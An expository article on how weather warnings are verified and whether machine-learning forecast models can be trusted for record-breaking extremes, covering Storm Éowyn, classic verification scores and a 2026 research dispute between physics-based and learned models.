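# Trust and verification of machine-learning models in early-warning systems for extreme weather

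## How a weather warning is made and how it is scored

Weather services warn the public of storms, floods, heat and other dangerous weather, and have used computer models to forecast it since the 1950s. For most of that time the models were physics-based, meaning that they computed future weather by solving equations of atmospheric motion. Learned models, which many sources call "AI" or "data-driven" models, came into use alongside them in the 2020s. A learned model gets its rules from past weather data by machine learning and does not solve equations of motion when it makes a forecast. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) rates the early examples, from Huawei, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, as comparable with a leading physics-based forecast while using negligible computing power. Weather centres now run learned models operationally, which means they run them on a schedule, with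 support, to produce real forecasts.

What a weather service should require of a learned model before relying on it for warnings depends partly on verification, which means comparing forecasts with what happened, using stated measures. Verification is hard because the weather that calls for a warning is rare, and most of any model's record comes from ordinary days. The requirements also depend on where the model is used in the warning process. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2023) describes an early-warning system as an integrated system that tells people hazardous weather is coming and informs how governments, communities and individuals can act. Only half of the world's countries report having an adequate one. Golding, in *Towards the “Perfect” Weather Warning*, describes the process as a pathway from observations to a weather forecast, a hazard forecast (the flood rather than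 the rain), an impact forecast, a warning message and finally a protective decision. Different organisations are responsible for different parts of this pathway, and even a good forecast can't protect people if one organisation fails to pass it on to the next.

### The warning for Storm Éowyn

Storm Éowyn reached western Ireland before dawn on 24 January 2025. Preliminary figures show that it broke the Irish land records for ten-minute mean wind (142 km/h) and gusts (184 km/h) at Mace Head, County Galway. In the Republic, 768,000 customers lost power.

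The warning began with observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental body that supplies global forecasts to national weather services. It receives about 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). Most come from satellites, which measure radiation rather than temperature or humidity directly. A process called data assimilation therefore combines all the measurements into a physically coherent best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, called the analysis, from which a forecast starts.

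ECMWF ran its physics-based model many times from the analysis, with slight variations, to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread represents uncertainty. In *Forecasts for Storm Éowyn*, Magnusson, Duffy and Creagh date the first signal to 18 January. That gave a lead time, the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, of about six days. The 19 January forecast put the centre of the danger too far south, but the danger area already covered most of the island. By 21 January, half of the ensemble's members predicted gusts at Mace Head stronger than any in the model's own climate for the season.

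Model output is usually statistically corrected before anyone acts on it. Comparing past forecasts with observations reveals a model's systematic errors, which a formula then removes from the new forecast. For example, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes a US National Hurricane Center tool that weights several models by their past performance and tries to correct the bias of each.

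Forecasters consult all of this as guidance before they issue an official forecast. At Met Éireann, the Irish weather service, successive model runs agreed on the storm's track and depth, which gave forecasters the confidence to issue high-level warnings relatively early. A few ensemble members had extreme mean winds, in one case above 50 m/s, and forecasters would generally discount such members as outliers. Red warnings eventually covered the whole country.

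The UK Met Office's *A look back on Storm Éowyn* describes the warnings day by day. The Met Office issued a yellow warning on 20 January, before the storm existed as a distinct system, and named the storm on the 21st. It issued an amber warning on the 22nd and a red warning for Northern Ireland and parts of Scotland on the 23rd. The government sent emergency alerts to everyone in the red areas that day, and advisers gave emergency responders 152 briefings over the week. The motoring organisation RAC recorded markedly fewer breakdowns in the worst-hit areas. This is consistent with drivers heeding the warnings, although road closures would also have reduced breakdowns.

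ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), was still pre-operational at the time, but it ran on the same storm. Magnusson and colleagues compare forecasts started 30 hours ahead:

| | Lowest pressure (hPa) | Strongest mean wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 941 | 38 |
| Physics-based forecast | 940 | 44 |
| Learned forecast (AIFS) | 935 | 30 |

Both models predicted the storm's position very well. The learned model made the low too deep but its winds too weak, which is odd because a deeper low normally brings stronger winds. Its 30 m/s wind is just below hurricane force on the Beaufort scale, which starts at about 33 m/s. The physics-based model made the winds too strong by nearly as much. These errors are uncertain because the strongest wind probably blew in a narrow band over the sea where no buoy could measure it, so the analysis may be wrong too.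 One storm is weak evidence, but Magnusson and colleagues report that the result agrees with the windstorms they had evaluated before.

Learned models can be used in other steps besides the forecast. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) uses one learned model to build the analysis from scattered station reports and a second to carry it forward. ECMWF is working on forecasts made directly from observations, without an analysis, which Pinnington (2026) presents as a separate line of development in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*. Systems that learn from observations alone still perform significantly worse than operational physics-based forecasts. Learned models are easier to introduce in statistical correction because its formulas already come from past data. PINA's *‘Don’t switch your brain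 off’* (2026) reports that Andrew Tupper, WMO's chief of early warning services, also sees uses for learned models at the end of the warning chain, in translating urgent cyclone warnings and in combining a hazard forecast with data on where vulnerable people live.

### Two kinds of model, single forecasts and ensembles

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes over a short time step, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. The model represents processes smaller than a box with approximate formulas, which have errors of their own. One such error appeared in the forecasts for Storm Éowyn, where ECMWF traced the ensemble members with extreme winds largely to a scheme that randomly varies the exchange of momentum at the surface. The developers could find the fault because the scheme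 is a distinct part of the model with a known function.

AIFS instead has an encoder that compresses the state of the atmosphere, a processor that has learned how that compressed state evolves, and a decoder that turns the result back into a map, according to ECMWF's user guide. In training, the system repeatedly predicts the next state from a known one, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. To make a forecast, it repeatedly uses its latest prediction as the next starting point. ECMWF trained it mainly on ERA5, a reanalysis, or consistent reconstruction of past weather. It used the years 1979 to 2022 for the version that gives a single forecast and 1979 to 2017 for the ensemble version, then fine-tuned on its operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. A fair test requires weather the model has not learned from, such as Storm Éowyn, which came after those years.

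Learned models still depend partly on physics-based ones. The reanalyses they are trained on are produced with physics-based models, a dependence that *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) suggests people may have overlooked. Most learned models also need a conventional analysis to start from, as *HealDA* (2026) notes for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and their successors. If a weather service switched off its physics-based system, it would therefore also lose the starting point for most of its learned forecasts.

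The first generation of learned models minimised mean squared error, which Lang and Magnusson explain tends to produce overly smooth fields. Suppose the wind at a port tomorrow will be either 40 m/s or 10 m/s, with equal chances, depending on where a storm passes. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 25 m/s, which will not happen. A model that learns to give such answers can have an excellent average score and still underestimate the storms that matter most.

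An ensemble represents the same uncertainty by running many forecasts, whereas a deterministic forecast gives one outcome. Some members may have winds of 40 m/s and others 10, and the share above a danger threshold is an estimate of the probability of exceeding it. Centres in Europe and the United States have run physics-based ensembles since 1992. Smoothing also shrinks the differences among members, so the ensemble may understate the uncertainty. ECMWF (2025) put a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts into operation on 1 July 2025, a few months after the single-forecast AIFS, and found gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures such as surface temperature. The Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium adds that the learned ensemble runs over ten times faster and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy, but has a resolution of 31 km, against 9 km for the physics-based ensemble.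 The band of extreme wind in a storm like Éowyn is often about 30 miles (48 km) across, which is only one or two points on a 31 km grid. ECMWF has since announced upgrades to both systems, so the figures for Éowyn describe an early version of AIFS.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model when something is at stake. Trustworthiness means the model has properties that would justify that reliance. A forecaster who ignores a good model out of habit trusts it too little. Over-reliance is the opposite error of following a model in situations where its record does not justify doing so.

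The signs that win a forecaster's confidence are not always good evidence. Met Éireann's forecasters reasonably gained confidence when successive runs agreed, but runs of one model share its faults and can all make the same mistake. Test results can mislead too. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, warn that as evaluation increasingly shapes development, models may come to perform well on everything that is tested and so earn unwarranted trust in their untested behaviour. They apply this warning to physics-based models as well, whose developers also tune them towards good scores. Tupper advises Pacific weather services to use AI but "keep our brains switched on", since it can confidently produce a wrong answer from poor information. That advice is sound, but forecasters also need a record of hits and misses to decide which of two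 conflicting forecast maps to doubt.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The standard bookkeeping for yes-or-no warnings goes back to a quarrel over tornadoes, which Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. Pooled over three months, his results were these:

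| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which for the whole table is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a person who never forecast a tornado would have scored 2,752 / 2,803, or 98.2%. Both scores are high because correct forecasts of no tornado, which are the easiest to make, far outnumber all other outcomes.

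Three measures leave them out:

- Probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses). This is the share of events that had a warning. Finley: 28 / 51 = 55%.
- False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms). This is the share of warnings with no event. Finley: 72 / 100 = 72%.
- Critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms). Finley: 28 / 123 = 23%.

A forecaster can get a perfect probability of detection or a perfect false alarm ratio by ignoring the other score. Had Finley forecast a tornado on all 2,803 occasions, his probability of detection would have been 100% and his false alarm ratio 98.2%. For that reason, WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* advises using the two scores together. The critical success index combines them, and Finley's would have fallen to 1.8% if he had always forecast a tornado.

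Gilbert invented this index, which was later renamed, but he thought it fell "far short of a just measure" because it is lower for rare events than for common ones even when the skill is equal. He proposed subtracting the hits expected by chance. With 100 forecasts and 51 tornado occasions in 2,803, chance yields about two hits, and Finley's score falls from 0.228 to 0.216. Within months, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure, the probability of detection minus the share of occasions without a tornado for which one was forecast. Finley scores 0.523 on it. The same table therefore gives 97%, 23%, 22% or 52%, depending on the measure, so a reader given a single score for a new model has reason to ask which measure was used.

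Scoring a warning depends on somebody observing the event. Finley thought his 800-odd reporting stations were too few for the territory, and a correct forecast would count as a false alarm if nobody reported the tornado. Glahn (2005) also notes that the number of correct negatives is unknown for real tornado warnings; there is no natural way to count the times and places where nobody warned and nothing happened. The critical success index can still be calculated, because it depends only on the other two measures: 1/CSI = 1/POD + 1/(1 − FAR) − 1. However, it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which few people who have to decide on an evacuation would agree with.

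### Probabilities and when to act on them

An ensemble gives probabilities rather than the yes-or-no forecasts Finley had to make. The first thing to check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. An event given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. The US National Hurricane Center checks its outlooks for tropical cyclone formation this way. Cangialosi and colleagues found that its forecasters' 48-hour probabilities for the Atlantic in 2025 were generally well calibrated, but that in the seven-day outlook, cyclones formed more often than forecast when the stated probability was 10% to 30%.

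A forecaster who had announced a 1.8% chance of a tornado every time in 1884 would have been perfectly calibrated over the season but of no use to anyone. The Brier score, which G. W. Brier published in 1950, reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts separate dangerous days from safe ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

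The square is there for a reason. Suppose the true probability is p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no influence on the last term. The first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p, so honesty gives the best expected score. A score with this property is a proper score. (There are further scores for the tail of a distribution, where record-breaking weather lies.)

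If Finley's yes-or-no forecasts are read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, their Brier score is 95 / 2,803 = 0.034. A constant forecast of 1.8% does better, scoring 0.018. But a tornado followed 28% of the time when Finley forecast one and 0.9% of the time when he didn't. Replacing yes and no with those two probabilities improves his score to 0.015, which beats the constant forecast. This uses hindsight, since the frequencies come from the same data being scored, but it shows that Finley could tell dangerous days from safe ones and that the yes-or-no format overstated how sure he could be. Comparing Brier scores with that of a constant forecast is essential because the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a low score without skill.

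Whether a 28% chance deserves action depends on who is asking. Let C be the cost of protection and L the loss that protection would prevent. Someone who protects pays C whatever the weather does. Someone who does not protect loses L with probability p, an expected loss of pL. Protection is the cheaper course when C < pL, that is, when

p > C / L.

A port that can secure its cranes for $20,000, and would otherwise lose $200,000 in a severe storm, has a threshold of 10%. It should act when the probability of a storm is 30%, because its expected loss without protection is $60,000, but not at 5%, when the expected loss is $10,000. If the port had acted on all hundred of Finley's tornado forecasts, it would have spent $2 million and saved 28 × $200,000 = $5.6 million, despite 72 false alarms. A neighbouring port whose protection costs $100,000 has a threshold of 50% and would have spent $10 million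 to save the same $5.6 million, so the two ports could reasonably respond differently to the same forecasts.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If a model gives 5% on days when the true chance is 15%, the port leaves its cranes loose and is worse off by an average of $10,000 each time. The rule also considers each decision separately and counts only money, so it leaves out deaths and any effect of false alarms on people's readiness to act next time. And a public warning goes to everyone, whatever their threshold. Graded colours help somewhat. The Met Office reserves red for the most severe weather with a likely danger to life, but anyone whose precautions cost little could have acted on the yellow warning for Éowyn three days earlier.

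### Few events, wide uncertainty

All of these measures are estimates from a sample, and for extreme weather the sample is small. Suppose a model detected 8 of the 10 severe storms in its trial period. Its probability of detection is 80%, but 10 storms are compatible with a wide range of true rates. If the true rate were 44%, the model would still detect 8 or more storms in 10 one time in forty. If it were 97%, the model would detect 8 or fewer equally often. The usual 95% confidence interval is the range between these two rates, about 44% to 97%. A second model with 6 hits in 10 has an interval from 26% to 88%, so the trial cannot show which model is better. With 80 hits in 100, the interval narrows to roughly 71% to 87%. For Finley's 28 hits in 51, it is 40% to 69%.

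Pooling events from more places and years gives a larger sample, but WMO cautions that it can hide differences in performance and pull the result towards the most common conditions, such as days with no severe weather or regions with many instruments. Splitting the record by season, region or intensity avoids this but makes the samples small again. The calculation above also assumes that the ten storms were independent. Ten tornadoes from a single afternoon, all under the same weather pattern, provide less information than ten from separate days, so the interval should be wider than the one calculated.

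## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind: a dispute over learned models

Record-breaking weather is the extreme case of the small-sample problem, because the place has no earlier example of it. An event is record-breaking if it is more extreme than anything in a stated historical period for that place and time of year. Such events are dangerous partly because people prepare for what they have lived through. They also raise a doubt about learned models, whose rules come from examples and may not work beyond the range of those examples. The equations in a physics-based model, by contrast, hold at 41 °C just as they do at 39 °C. Between April and October 2026, researchers published opposing conclusions on whether learned models forecast records worse than physics-based ones.

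### A quarter of a million records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, overcame the shortage of events by looking for records across a global grid. For each of 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these limits in their test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. A mild January afternoon could therefore set a heat record if no January from 1979 to 2017 had been as warm there. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

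These totals contain much less independent evidence than their size suggests. The old limit stayed in place all year, so a cell that passed it five times contributed five records, and one heatwave could add repeated records in thousands of neighbouring cells. Even with this repeated counting, heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the test cases, so they hardly affected a model's average score.

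The study compared five learned models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. All six are deterministic, meaning that each gives a single forecast. Three of the learned models were the standard versions of GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi, which start from ERA5. The other two were versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational analysis, as a live service would. Zhang and colleagues measured each model's root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

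Over all cases in 2020, the learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time, and all except Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. This bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues liken it to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but only mildly.

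They concluded that weather services should keep running physics-based models alongside learned ones, and that early-warning systems should not rely on learned models alone without further testing. KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), the press release from the lead author's institute, states that a systematic underestimate could make a warning come too late or not at all. The press release refers to AI weather models in general and does not use the word "deterministic", which is central to much of the later dispute.

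### The authors' own checks

Zhang and colleagues anticipated several objections and repeated the test for 2018, when conditions in the tropical Pacific were quite different. HRES again performed best. It also performed best when they kept only the largest exceedance per cell and month, which reduces the repeated counting. Replacing calendar months with a 31-day window around each date cut the number of heat records to 90,471 but left the ranking unchanged.

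A more serious objection is that the main test measured errors against different reference data, ERA5 for the standard learned models and the operational analysis for HRES. This is common practice, since each kind of model is then evaluated against the data it was designed around. To put the models on the same reference, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the operational analysis for all of them. HRES still had smaller errors on records, although its own forecasts start from that analysis.

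Because they had chosen their cases by what happened, they also ran two checks. In the first, they chose cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and got similar results. This sample was much smaller, and it left out every record that GraphCast had failed to forecast, although missing records was one of GraphCast's main faults. In the second, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down to trade misses against false alarms. At a given probability of detection, HRES had a lower false alarm ratio than GraphCast for all three kinds of record. This is better evidence than the error on records alone, because it includes false alarms and makes some allowance for a model whose forecasts are too low.

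### Why a mean forecast falls short of a record

The replies start from how these learned models get their rules. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature Y has a mean of m, given everything the starting analysis reveals, and that a model forecasts x. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − x)²] = (x − m)² + Var(Y).

The model cannot change the variance, and the first term is zero when x equals m. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the conditional mean, the average of the outcomes still possible. This is why the best single forecast for the port facing winds of 10 or 40 m/s was 25. The possible outcomes differ more in forecasts further ahead, so their average becomes flatter.

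HRES calculates one physically possible future rather than an average. That future may overshoot an extreme, hit it or miss it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing HRES with models that average confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

Choosing cases by their outcome also makes a forecast look biased. Suppose that on certain days the temperature will be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C with equal chances. A perfect mean forecast is 39 °C every time, and its errors cancel out over all the days. If the old record is 39 °C and a researcher keeps only the days that broke it, the remaining temperatures average 41 °C, so the forecast looks 2 °C too low. If the researcher keeps only the days that broke the record by more than 2 °C, it looks 3 °C too low. The apparent bias grows with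 the margin even though the forecast has no built-in cap.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general case. For a perfect mean forecast μ, an outcome Z and a threshold u that the outcome may or may not exceed,

E[μ − Z | Z > u] < 0,

and raising u can only increase the shortfall or leave it unchanged. Growing underprediction is therefore what one would expect even from an ideal mean forecast, and it can't by itself show that a model is unable to extrapolate. The proof holds for a fixed state of knowledge. Real curves pool many places and weather situations, so it doesn't dictate their exact shape, and it doesn't rule out a cap either.

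Selection by outcome can also reward bad forecasts, a problem that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated with a simulation. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. Another always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time. These were their mean squared errors:

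| Forecast | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

A forecaster who always predicts disaster is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme events. This creates a dilemma for honest forecasters when people judge forecasts only on the disasters that occurred, because always predicting disaster then earns the best score.

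HRES was not an extremist forecaster in this sense, since its average bias over all cases was small. Lerch and colleagues also found that the effect disappears when the outcome is highly predictable. This suggests that selection does not explain all of Zhang and colleagues' result, because the lead of HRES was widest in the first days of the forecast, when weather is most predictable.

### A score that counts false alarms too

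A fair test of records needs a score that concentrates on extremes without discarding the days on which no record fell. The starting point is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from a single yes-or-no event to a whole range of temperatures:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, y is the temperature that occurs, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the event "z or lower". The integral adds these scores over all values of z. The result is in degrees, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives a single temperature, it equals the absolute error.

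The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the part above a threshold t, such as the old record:

twCRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz, for z from t upwards.

An equivalent method is to raise every forecast value and every outcome below t to t, then calculate the ordinary CRPS. The score remains proper because the threshold comes from past data, not the outcome.

If the old record is 40 °C and the ensemble members are 37, 38, 39, 41 and 42 °C, raising the values below that threshold to 40 gives 40, 40, 40, 41 and 42. The "fair" version of the score, which removes the effect of ensemble size, is the average distance of the members from the outcome minus half the average distance between pairs of members.

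- If 43 °C occurs, the distances from the outcome are 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which average 2.4. The ten pairs of members differ by 1 on average, and half of that is 0.5. The score is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9.
- If 38 °C occurs, the outcome also becomes 40. The distances are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.6, and the score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

Two other ensembles show what the score rewards:

| Ensemble | Score if 43 °C occurs | Score if 38 °C occurs |
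|---|---|---|
| 37, 38, 39, 41, 42 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Five members at 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Five members at 43 | 0 | 3 |

The ensemble that always predicts 43 °C would look perfect if it were scored only on record days. Over all days, the result depends on how often records are broken. If the outcome is always either 43 °C or 38 °C, the spread-out ensemble scores better than the cautious one when 43 °C occurs more than one time in twelve, and better than the alarmist one unless 43 °C occurs more than about 60% of the time. The score is the same for five members at 20 °C as for five at 39 °C, so it can only supplement a score for the whole distribution.

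### What single forecasts contain after correction

Zhang and colleagues tested raw model output, without the correction that weather services usually apply. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) recommends applying the same statistical correction to AI and numerical weather prediction models before comparing them. One reason is that squared error may favour models trained to minimise it.

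*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to records in June 2026. The method uses the outcomes that followed past forecasts of a given value to turn each new forecast into a range of outcomes with probabilities. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must never lead to lower probabilities of high temperatures. For example, a model might never forecast more than 39 °C, even though temperatures of 41 °C have often followed its forecasts of 38.5 °C. The model is biased, but a forecast of 38.5 °C is still useful evidence that a record may be coming, and the corrected forecast includes the chance of 41 °C.

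Scored this way on 2020, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, record type and lead time tested. But Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same year they scored, so their figures are an upper limit on what a service could achieve. When they fitted it to 2018 and 2019 for two of the models, accuracy generally fell more at more extreme thresholds.

A parallel test by Biegert and colleagues gave a more mixed result. It compared 2022 forecasts from HRES with those from operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, using the same starting analysis and verification data for all four. HRES was best on observed records, as in April. After correction, it was still best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The learned models forecast records less often than HRES, so their errors were mostly misses, while those of HRES were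 mostly false alarms. Biegert and colleagues attribute the change in ranking mainly to poor calibration, which a service can correct, and less to an inability to tell record-breaking situations from others.

### Learned ensembles on record heat

An ensemble avoids the problem of the mean forecast because some members can exceed the record even when their average does not. In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues tested two of Google's operational learned ensembles on land temperatures from 2022. WeatherGen, the operational form of GenCast, has 56 members, and WeatherNext 2 has 64. Google's developers trained WeatherNext 2 on CRPS, which penalises forecasts with too little spread. The researchers compared both ensembles with raw and statistically corrected forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble.

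Wessel and colleagues corrected the forecasts with a standard method that fits a bell-shaped distribution at each grid cell and calculates its centre and width from the ensemble's mean and spread. They fitted the method to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

The first two columns below cover forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from 12 hours to five days. Skill is the percentage by which the Brier score for record heat was lower (better) than that of the raw physics-based ensemble. The occurrence ratio is the number of records that occurred divided by the number the forecast probabilities implied, so a value above 1 means the ensemble forecast too few.

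| Ensemble | Skill on records | Occurrence ratio | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | baseline | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

For about two in five heat records, no member of the raw physics-based ensemble was as hot as the outcome. On 19 July 2022, for example, London was hotter than in any member of the ensemble forecast that ECMWF had started 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles missed far fewer records this way, and the probabilities they gave for records added up to almost the number that occurred.

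The corrected physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, partly because it forecast about 39% too many. The last column covers only records that happened, so over-forecasting improves the results there, as it did the extremist's score. Both learned ensembles have better Brier scores, which also account for false alarms.

Wessel and colleagues also found that, on record days, HRES lay above the mean of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. They argue that its error on records is low because a single run does not shrink towards an average. That can't be the whole explanation, because a run picked at random from the ensemble would lie above the ensemble mean only about half the time, even on record days. HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, and it shares that grid with the operational analysis that identified the records, which may account for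 part of the difference.

The advantage of the learned ensembles also varied by region, so a weather service in Australia or the southern mid-latitudes could not rely on the global figure. WeatherGen's skill on record heat there was only 1–2%, while WeatherNext 2's was 9–12%.

### Cold, wind and larger margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues, also in October 2026, extended the test to cold and wind and to records broken by a wide margin. They compared four learned ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) with the physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. Their historical period was longer, from 1979 to 2021. They measured the margin relative to the local year-to-year standard deviation of the month's extreme, because a degree above the record is more unusual in the tropics than in Siberia.

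For temperature, all four learned ensembles scored better than the physics-based one at the old record. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% lower for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage was only 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The advantage for heat grew to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record, whereas a cap on the learned forecasts would be expected to make it disappear at larger margins. However, only 28 cases went that far, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave.

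The learned ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of them were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 had both fallen about 5% behind the physics-based ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of it at every margin and lead time.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in score on record heat came from cases in which no record fell, because it had put less probability on records that did not occur. On the heat records that did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble, and 18% worse on the most extreme 28. These figures come from cases chosen by outcome, which favours an ensemble that forecast such extreme heat more than eight times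 as often as it happened. Avoiding false alarms helps a warning service, but it does not mean that the model predicts the most extreme days better. WeatherNext 2 did predict the most extreme cold better, with an average error on the tail of 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble.

### Which data count as the truth

Both October tests found that the ranking of models could change with the data used for verification. ECMWF produces ERA5 with an older version of its model on a grid of about 31 km, whereas its operational analysis in 2022 came from a newer version on a grid of about 9 km. The two datasets differ most over mountains and coasts, and far more on extremes than on ordinary weather. In the test by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

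Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the April comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid to see how much this matters. They held the forecasts and the list of records fixed and changed only the data from which they calculated the errors. These are the root mean square errors two days ahead:

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against operational analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
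|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For record heat, HRES was the worst of the four models when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against the operational analysis. The ranking of HRES reversed in the same way for record cold. For heat, the reversal persisted even among cases in which a learned model and HRES had both forecast a record, so the April test, which selected events by forecast, does not settle the matter. For record wind, HRES had the smallest errors against both datasets, but only when records were selected by outcome. When HRES and a learned model had both forecast a wind record, the learned model was closer to ERA5. This comparison also used a coarser grid than the April test, so it was not an exact repeat.

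The learned ensembles' scores also depend on the reference data. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, which were trained partly on ECMWF's operational analyses, lost most of their advantage on record heat when Wessel and colleagues checked them against ERA5. In that comparison, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when checked against ERA5 but lost to it when checked against the operational analysis. A learned model reproduces the local peculiarities of its training data, so it scores better against a reference that shares them.

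The choice of reference may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records in 2022, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many of the most extreme ones. The studies used different margins, grids and references. Van Velthoven and colleagues suspect that the ensemble is at a disadvantage in their test because its climate differs from ERA5's. This mismatch might account for part of the learned models' growing advantage on extreme heat.

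Thermometer readings can help resolve the dispute, although both analyses already use them. Against 5,778 weather stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than the headline figures but in the same direction. However, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a grid cell represents an area and a thermometer measures a single point, but forecasts used for warnings still need local correction.

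### What the replies refute

The October results refute the general claim that learned models forecast record heat worse than physics-based ones. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble because those models learn from the same history. But two groups using different grids, historical periods and reference data both found that learned ensembles outperformed the physics-based one on heat in 2022. The two tests are not fully independent, because they share a year, a physics-based system and one learned model, WeatherNext 2. The replies also show that growing bias does not imply a cap on what a model can predict, since a perfect mean forecast would have the same pattern.

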